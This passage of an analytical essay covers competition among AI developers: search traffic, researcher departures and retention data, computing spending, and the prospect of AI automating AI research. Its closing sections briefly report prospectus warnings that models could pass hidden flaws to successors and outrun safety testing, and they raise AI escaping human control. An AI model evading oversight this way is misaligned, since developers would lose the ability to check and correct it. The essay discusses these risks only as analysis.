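Chatbots replace very little of this lost traffic. Ahrefs found that Google supplied 24.7 percent of visits to more than 118,000 websites in October 2026, while ChatGPT supplied 0.36 percent. NZ Herald reported that Americans reached news sites about 25 million times through ChatGPT from January to May 2025, compared with 9.5 billion times through search engines. These ratios exaggerate Google's lead in searches, because someone who gets a full answer from ChatGPT often has no reason to click on a link.

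Publishers may lose visitors even if Google loses no users, because some people read Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of its results, and leave without clicking a link. Lost clicks therefore don't prove that ChatGPT is replacing Google, though people often cite them as proof. UCLA Anderson Review says AI Overviews appear on about a fifth of results pages, while Advanced Web Ranking found them on about half of the searches it tested with its tracking tool.

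### Why Google kept its searches

Much of what people do with ChatGPT is not search. Graphite, using the study by OpenAI and Harvard, reports that 34.6 percent of ChatGPT messages asked it to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code, and another 13.8 percent neither asked for information nor set a task. Some of the remaining messages ask for advice that people would probably not have typed into a search engine, such as how to handle a difficult conversation with their manager. Fry said that people first used ChatGPT mainly for writing and programming, and asked it more of their everyday questions over the past year.

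Google says AI has also increased the number of questions people ask it. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, argues that people used to drop many questions because finding an answer seemed like too much work, and that AI makes these worth asking. Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, said that most AI Mode queries were additional. Google has an interest in making this claim and hasn't published the data. If true, it would explain how chatbots and search could grow at the same time, which forecasts based on a fixed number of questions couldn't.

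Default settings helped Google too, and Nadella gave them as the main reason for Bing's failure. But when Google's lawyer questioned him, the lawyer cited examples of people who had switched to Google on devices where Bing was the default. Many people also thought Google was better than Bing, and a chat feature didn't change that.

Google's response mattered most, and the pessimists were most wrong about it. In *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026), Nick Fox, a senior Google executive, says he was surprised in 2022 by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was, and that people were willing to use it anyway. Google had held back partly because it expected people to care more about such faults. Once ChatGPT had shown that they didn't, Google could offer AI answers to people who were already using its search engine, while ChatGPT had to persuade them to go elsewhere.

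In 2022, Buchheit predicted that an AI would use the old search engine to gather information and links, then summarise them for the user. AI Overviews and AI Mode do this, and Pichai says Google is merging both with ordinary search, Free Press Journal reported. Buchheit was right about the new format, but he expected the change to happen within two years and to ruin Google. Seer Interactive, which had expected Google to survive, later admitted a related mistake in treating the contest as one that either Google or ChatGPT had to lose.

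Buchheit's warning about advertising may still come true. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) argues that of the causes of the recent slowdown, only AI Mode will keep growing, because Google is encouraging people to use it. Its writer runs a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, so he benefits if advertisers worry about this. Schindler confirmed that AI Mode earns less, but he didn't say how much less. Google is now showing ads there in ten more countries. Pichai compared the situation to the move to mobile phones, when Google also improved the product first and worked out how to make money from it later.

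These results did not reassure investors. Alphabet's shares fell by about 13 percent the day after it reported them, their largest one-day fall on record, although heavy spending on data centres also worried shareholders.

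## Whether the leader kept its researchers

Google could rebuild its search engine around AI because it already employed many of the people who knew how to train a large language model. Few people had that experience in 2022. Kai-Fu Lee expected talent to gather at the leading companies because they would have the best models to work on, plenty of chips for experiments and shares that were likely to rise. Their researchers would then extend the companies' lead, which would attract more researchers.

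But success also gives researchers reasons to leave. Investors will back a start-up run by someone who helped build ChatGPT, and a rival will pay a great deal for an employee who knows which methods worked and which failed after months of effort. Staff whose shares have made them rich can afford to resign over a disagreement.

A researcher who leaves OpenAI takes knowledge to a rival, but OpenAI still has that person's colleagues and records. Departures may therefore help followers catch up even if they barely slow the leader down.

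### Why researchers can change employers so easily

In a non-compete agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California has treated nearly all such agreements as void since 1872. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a researcher can leave one and start at another within days.

The best evidence that this matters comes from Michigan, which also refused to enforce non-competes until its legislature repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to track inventors' job changes. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors changed jobs about 8 percent less often, relative to inventors in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger for people in narrow technical fields,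 which would include training large language models.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Outside that industry, Californians changed employers no more often than anyone else. California's refusal to enforce non-competes seems to permit job-hopping, but demand for people's skills seems to cause most of it. Google DeepMind has lost many prominent researchers even though it is based in London, where courts enforce reasonable non-competes.

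California still protects trade secrets. Apple has been suing OpenAI since July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees hired by OpenAI stole trade secrets, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. A company can sue over copied files but can hardly stop a former employee from remembering that a promising experiment failed.

### Who left OpenAI, and who came back

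| Date | Person | Move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to 2021 | Dario Amodei, head of research, and several colleagues | Left OpenAI and founded Anthropic |
| May to June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | Left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati, chief technology officer | Left OpenAI and founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 |
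| Summer 2025 | Shengjia Zhao and other researchers | OpenAI to Meta |
| January 2026 | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines Lab back to OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer, co-leader of Gemini | Google to OpenAI |
| August 2026 | Luke Metz | OpenAI to Meta |
| November 2026 | Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code | Anthropic to OpenAI |

OpenAI's most damaging departure came almost two years before ChatGPT, when the founders of Anthropic left. They included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper. They said they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely and left for that reason. ChatGPT's success can't have caused their departure, though it probably helped them raise money later.

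The departures of 2024 followed a failed attempt to remove Altman. OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Schulman led the invention of Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. When he left, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders still worked there.

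In 2025 Meta spent heavily to try to take the lead. It paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg often made offers in person to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei refused to match such offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached.

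Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the new unit's chief scientist. Meta also hired Gross from SSI and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Money didn't keep all of Meta's researchers for long. Tulloch left in September 2026, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its Muse models and assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*).

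OpenAI won back Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that at least two more researchers were leaving Thinking Machines, one of them for OpenAI. Metz then moved to Meta in August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026), so he had worked for three competing laboratories in eight months.

Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google to found a start-up. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought him back, but he left again less than two years later.

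Anthropic lost people too. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, was the third prominent member of its team to leave within about ten days, weeks before the company listed its shares, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?* reported that she and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had left for Cursor in 2025 and soon returned. Wu is a product manager, not a researcher, but she knows what Anthropic learned from turning an internal tool into one of its most successful products.

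### What the staffing figures show

Well-known departures attract attention but may not be typical. Two firms have tried to measure the wider flows.

| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The retention figures come from a May report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people leave at a constant rate, 80 percent retention after two years means about 11 percent leave each year, and 67 percent retention means about 18 percent do.

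People write their own LinkedIn profiles and may update them late. The figures also seem to cover all kinds of staff, so they can't show whether the best researchers stayed. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI staff don't have a separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire invests in young AI companies and uses the same database to help them recruit, so it benefits from publicity for the data. It has no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, though.

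SignalFire also put the ratio of engineers' moves between Anthropic and OpenAI at eight to one in Anthropic's favour, and between Anthropic and DeepMind at almost 11 to one. If these are ratios of head counts, they partly reflect the size of the companies. If one company has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and 1 percent of each group moves to the other company, 30 people move one way and 10 the other. The ratio is three to one, although neither company is more attractive. Size alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of eight to one, but the difference in appeal is probably smaller than that ratio suggests.

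The newer figures come from an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company, published in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and interns.

Zeki's ratios depend on growth as well as loyalty. A company with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 in a year and ends it with 2,000 must have hired 1,100, or 11 per departure. If it ends the year with 1,100, it hired only two per departure, although just as many people left. In general,

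hires per departure = 1 + growth rate / leaving rate

Zeki says that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by about 97 percent. At those rates, the formula implies that Anthropic's departures in a year equal about 7 percent of its staff at the start of the year, compared with 21 percent at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. But SignalFire's retention data imply similar departure rates, so Anthropic seems to keep its people better, though its fast growth exaggerates the difference.

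SignalFire's later report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), is harder to reconcile with this. SignalFire reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams two to three times faster than they were losing people. If that means three hires per departure, and Anthropic grew as fast as Zeki says, about three-quarters of its engineers would have left in a year. SignalFire's retention figure rules that out, so the two firms must have measured different groups or different things. SignalFire (2026) gave no new retention figures for individual laboratories, but it found that human resources and recruiting make up 9.2 percent of staff at six leading laboratories, a larger share than at big technology companies.

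DeepMind's position has changed the most. In spring 2023 it hired 12 people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Of the people who left in the latest 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, joined Anthropic in June. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to found a start-up.

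Nolan also reports a "net loss" of specialists in language models and related systems, because they made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of new staff. That is a loss in share only. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

Current and former staff told Nolan that people left for higher pay, for shares in companies about to list, and because DeepMind had become more focused on products. Zeki's researchers also think that stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. In 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month delay on publishing some sensitive papers so that competitors couldn't benefit from them. But keeping methods secret may drive out researchers who want public credit, and they can take those methods to a rival.

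The talent loop therefore exists, but it favoured Anthropic more than OpenAI, even though Anthropic was far behind in users and, until the spring of 2026, in revenue. Researchers may care more about a company's likely growth than its current lead, since shares in a smaller company have more room to rise. This attraction may weaken now that Anthropic is a public company worth well over a trillion dollars. Some people speculated that Wu had left so she could sell her shares sooner, which she denied.

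### What the former OpenAI staff built

Not all of the companies that OpenAI's former leaders founded or joined have produced a frontier model, which suggests that building one takes more than a few exceptional people.

| Company | Started | First model | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, open to the public from March 2023 | Has had the top-scoring model several times |
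| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None by late August 2026 | No product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Well behind the leaders |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Tied for second on one index in October |

Anthropic needed about three years to match GPT-4 and has since passed OpenAI in revenue, which no other company in the table has come close to doing.

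Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that SSI had raised $7 billion and hired just over 50 people by August 2026, which is almost $140 million per employee. SSI has avoided ordinary products because it wants to build only a safe superintelligence, so the lack of a chatbot doesn't mean it has failed. Its research may be excellent, but outsiders can't check. One investor said that SSI's first model would come out in August, and Globes reported rumours that the model could keep learning after training.

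Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025. A year later it released its own model, Inkling, and admitted that it was not the best available, according to Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*. The company offers Inkling as a base for other firms to adapt. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reports that Inkling's successor scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Inkling 2 Small is cheap to run, so Meta's Muse Ember, which scored 36 three days later, is a fairer comparison.

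Meta's spending produced results much faster. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) notes that its earlier Llama models had lagged behind the rest of the industry. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the new unit's first model in April 2026, less than a year after the hiring campaign. By 2 September, a later version ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

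Meta's Muse Wonder Full, released in October, scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). Meta sold it only to subscribers of its programming tool. The standard version, Muse Wonder, scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), although the index may have changed its scale in between. Meta has clearly closed much of the gap but has not taken the lead.

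### People, computing power or organisation

Meta had plenty of chips and money when Llama fell behind, so computing power alone was not enough. Its new researchers arrived together with new leaders and a larger budget, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the researchers.

SSI's experience suggests that talented researchers need computing power too. In July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, invested in SSI and agreed to a partnership that will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), Sutskever said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a large Nvidia computer would make this possible. A press release about a chip deal would naturally stress chips, but Sutskever, one of the most admired researchers in the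 field, had worked for two years without releasing a model and now wanted far more hardware.

A study of star analysts at investment banks, whose performance the industry ranks every year, helps explain these results. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that analysts who changed employers usually did worse for at least five years. The decline was largest for those who moved alone or joined a weaker firm, while those who joined a stronger firm did about as well as before. Part of what looked like individual talent had therefore come from colleagues and the employer's resources.

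The pattern fits AI fairly well, although stock analysis is very different from training a model. Anthropic's founders left as a group that had already built GPT-3 together. Meta's recruits came from several laboratories, but they joined a company with enormous resources. Murati also took a team with her, but Thinking Machines had much less money than its largest rivals, and several senior people left within its first year.

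Some companies reached the frontier, or came close, without former OpenAI leaders. According to Fortune, DeepSeek and Moonshot built competitive models while recruiting from a different pool of researchers in China. They could learn from published research and perhaps from distillation, so they didn't have to discover everything themselves. Hiring experienced people from the leading company may still save a follower time.

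Anthropic's most unusual advantage may be that its people stayed. Training a model takes hundreds of people who depend on one another's work, and a lab that replaces a fifth of them each year has to keep teaching newcomers what the others already know. Retention could also be a result of success, since few people want to leave a company whose shares are rising quickly, and the figures don't distinguish cause from effect.

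### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI set nine more records on Epoch AI's index between Murati's departure and June 2026. In late 2026, thezvi still considered its GPT-6.2 Astra a frontier model, despite its faults (*AI #197*). This is strong evidence against the idea that a handful of famous people are decisive. OpenAI had other researchers who could take over, including Jakub Pachocki, who had worked there for years before he succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

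For a time, OpenAI may have relied on earlier work. SSI credits Sutskever with leading the research behind OpenAI's reasoning models, the first of which came out four months after he left. That explanation becomes less convincing with each new generation of models, and GPT-6 came out more than two years after his departure.

The same record is also evidence against the talent loop. OpenAI had the most famous product and usually the highest-scoring model, yet it lost most of its early leaders, and it was typically only a few weeks ahead of its best rival. The departures probably reduced OpenAI's lead much more than its ability to build models. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed, OpenAI might not have built better models, but Anthropic, its strongest competitor, would not exist.

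Lists of famous names may also be a poor guide to how expertise spreads. Newspapers report when a chief scientist resigns, but an engineer unknown outside the company may know more about keeping a training run from failing. Zeki's data cover thousands of such people, who change employers without any announcement.

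## Whether revenue buys a capability lead

OpenAI's head start could also have led to better models by bringing in more money. Customers bring in revenue, and investors add more money when revenue grows fast. The company spends this money on chips, which it mostly rents in other firms' data centres. It uses some of the chips to answer customers' questions and the rest to train new models and test ideas for later ones. If the research succeeds, the better models attract more customers.

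### From a customer's $100 to a training run

For every $100 that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, it spent about $55 on computing. Based on estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), about $15 of this went on serving paying customers and up to $4 on free access to Claude. The rest, at least $36, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

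A year earlier, Anthropic spent $201 on computing for every $100 of revenue, including at least $103 on computing for research. Its revenue couldn't cover this spending, so investors funded the rest.

Computing capacity also takes a long time to arrive. Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of what it used in spring 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI earned several times as much as Anthropic in those years, but Anthropic still got the chips it needed. It passed OpenAI in revenue that spring, and its Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Epoch AI's index in June.

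Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. Yet it told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. Turning money into computing power can take more than a year, so a sudden rise in revenue does little for the next model.

### How much money each company has

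Alphabet's capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips, was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about five times OpenAI's revenue for the quarter.

| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $127.6 billion | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Spending in that quarter | $51.4 billion (capital spending) | – | nearly $10 billion (computing) |
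| Earlier fundraising | – | $122 billion in March 2026 | $141.1 billion in total by June 2026 |
| Latest fundraising | $41.1 billion in the third quarter | $11 billion by 6 November | $107.3 billion in November |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | – | – | $131.8 billion |
| Computing commitments it must pay | – | unclear | at least $417 billion |
| All computing commitments | – | over $1.4 trillion | about $895 billion |

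The two spending figures are not strictly comparable, because Alphabet buys equipment that will last for years, while Anthropic mostly rents computing capacity. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. That spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

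Newspapers give different totals for Anthropic's commitments because some include contracts it could cancel or hasn't signed. TechCentral.ie reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a similar amount from an earlier Reuters report, which put the total at $518 billion and about 80 percent of it, or roughly $414 billion, as binding. It also cites MarketWatch's total of $807 billion for potential spending. Parekh arrived at $750 billion by including up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

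The newest total, from Anthropic's amended prospectus, is $895.4 billion. It is unclear how much of this Anthropic could still cancel, but $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford it for now, because its September cash and the money it raised in November would together cover the $69.8 billion more than three times over. Later bills will be larger. Tom's Hardware estimates the five biggest contracts alone will average $103 billion a year once all the capacity is available.

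OpenAI has said it is committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. It has found investors harder to persuade since the spring. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation in the autumn, but scaled this back after AI companies' shares fell. It settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. At its third-quarter rate of losses, $20 billion would last less than six months, though OpenAI can also draw on its March round. Amazon promised $35 billion of that round only if OpenAI lists its shares or reaches artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work.

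Long chip contracts make it riskier to use revenue to build a capability lead. A company that orders chips years ahead has a great advantage if its customers keep spending more, but it still has to pay for the chips if those customers move to a rival's better model.

### Money for the companies behind

Alphabet shows why leading the chatbot market doesn't bring the largest research budget. Google Search, which was already enormous before ChatGPT existed, pays for much of its spending. But Alphabet's current income doesn't cover all of it. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that in the third quarter Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than the cash its business produced, and raised $28.7 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares.

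A simplified calculation shows how much of a lead extra money could buy. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on its developer's computing power and that every company's computing grows at the same rate. A follower then matches the leader's current model when its own computing has grown to the leader's current level:

lead in months = 12 × log(R) / log(G)

*R* is the leader's computing power divided by its rival's, and *G* is the factor by which computing power grows each year. With fourfold annual growth, a company with twice its rival's computing power is six months ahead, and one with five times as much is 14 months ahead.

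Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was about five times Anthropic's computing bill, yet Google has never been close to 14 months ahead. By September 2026 it had held first place on Epoch AI's index for only 39 days. One reason is that much of the equipment Alphabet buys serves Search, YouTube and outside customers, including Anthropic, which plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services. Differences in researchers and methods are probably another reason.

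Investors also weaken the leader's advantage by funding its competitors. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion in March 2026 and holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in the same round. In November it joined Microsoft, Google and four other technology companies in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These investors don't need to guess which developer will win, and several of them sell chips or computing to both companies. Developers further behind can raise money too. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions a $20 billion round for xAI and one of about $12 billion that DeepSeek was close to completing.

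Some companies rent chips to their direct competitors. SpaceX, which merged with xAI and now develops Grok, agreed in May to rent Anthropic computing power for $1.25 billion a month. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Hindustan Times (2026) reported that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. SpaceX evidently preferred a large and certain income to keeping those chips from a competitor. Anthropic got computing power quickly, but from a supplier that might later want it back.

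A large free audience can also slow research, because chips answering free users' questions can't train models at the same time. Only 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 100 million people, pay for it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Anthropic spends at most 7 percent of its computing budget on free access.

There is no equivalent public breakdown for OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites reported accounts for 2025 in which OpenAI spent $34 billion, close to half of it with Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. These figures don't show how much was spent on free users. Free users also offset some of their cost, since some see advertisements or later subscribe, and ChatGPT's fame surely made it easier for OpenAI to raise $122 billion.

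### "Closing the loop"

So far, revenue has allowed companies to keep competing but has not given any of them a large lead. That could change if AI did most of the work of building better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments for a decisive lead depend on this process.

According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, this is the company's central business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and tells investors that if the plan fails, the company will lose to its rivals. A leading company thus seems to expect that research speed will decide the competition and that its existing customers won't protect it.

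A prospectus is an awkward source for such a claim. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages. Anthropic also had to justify hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts, and a race to automate research is a good way to do so. But it had no obvious reason to admit how dangerous the plan could be. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that models might pass on hidden flaws to their successors and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to test them.

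Anthropic later told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It had not found that any current model crossed this threshold, but admitted that it had been slow to notice accelerations before. It also said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. It warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors, so a leader that stops to check its models may gain less from the loop than a follower that doesn't.

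### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of Claude's part in its AI research. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also looked for a sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI and didn't find one.

Simple arithmetic explains how both findings can be true. Suppose that research consists of steps that follow one another, and that AI takes over a share *a* of them and does them *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

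1 / (1 − a + a/s)

| Share of the work AI takes over | Overall speed if AI is ten times as fast | Overall speed if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Even if Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, and research would go only about a third faster. To double the pace, AI would need to take over at least half of the work. The effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because someone has to check the results and large experiments have to wait for chips.

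Anthropic asked whether *AI* had caused a lasting doubling, so its answer doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's internal index rose almost twice as fast after October 2025. More chips, new training methods and additional staff could all have contributed to the faster rise, and a year is a short time to separate their effects.

Cunningham and co-authors also concluded in September 2026 that the loop does not yet sustain itself. For it to do so, each improvement would have to bring about the next, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, even though the easier improvements have already been made. Anthropic and OpenAI currently increase their spending on computing three- or fourfold each year. If that growth stopped, progress would probably slow a great deal, however much code Claude writes.

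Some of the work is also hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. It predicts that a self-improving AI will face limits on how fast it can improve, at least at first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, nonetheless sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its successor without human involvement.

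### What customers would add to a stronger loop

A commercial lead might matter if AI could do the work of researchers, because money would then buy research much more directly. Today a company with twice its rival's revenue can't hire twice as many excellent researchers, because there aren't enough of them and many prefer to work elsewhere. It could, however, run twice as many copies of an AI researcher if it had twice as many chips.

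A company with large reserves could also stop serving customers for a while and use its chips for research. In early 2026, Anthropic used about a third of its computing to serve paying and free users. Moving all of it to research would have increased its research computing by about half. By the earlier formula, that increase equals three and a half months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. Anthropic would lose nearly all its revenue, but it has enough cash to survive that for some time. OpenAI would have to turn away 1.2 billion weekly users, and its losses make it less able to afford this.

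The leader could also keep its best model for its own staff. Rivals couldn't distil a model they had no access to, so imitation would slow just as the flywheel became stronger. Revenue from older models could fund this, provided customers were still satisfied with them.

The argument that several firms would enter together depends on how close they are now. A new record on Epoch AI's index has typically beaten the previous one by about seven weeks of progress. If one company's research suddenly became ten times as fast, a seven-week head start would be worth about 19 points, or 16 months of progress at the recent rate. That would be the largest lead in the index's records, which begin with GPT-4. But if a rival's research sped up by the same amount seven weeks later, the leader would have had little time to use its advantage.

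The leading companies also have similar resources. They can all raise tens of billions of dollars, buy from many of the same suppliers and hire one another's staff. Each has unreleased models, so using them privately gives an advantage only to the company whose models are better. If the loop strengthens gradually, as Claude's rising share of the work suggests, a rival could also notice the acceleration and move more of its chips to research.

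Anthropic doesn't seem to think it is safely ahead. In June it said it would support a pause in development only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. It would have less reason to insist on this if it believed nobody could catch up.

The second case looks stronger on current evidence, although it depends on the loop developing over months. If a single discovery made research a hundred times faster within days, even a few weeks' lead could be decisive. A company with a large income would be more likely to be among the first to reach that point, because it could run more experiments. But it wouldn't need the most customers to make the discovery, and Alphabet could pay for those experiments with money from Search.
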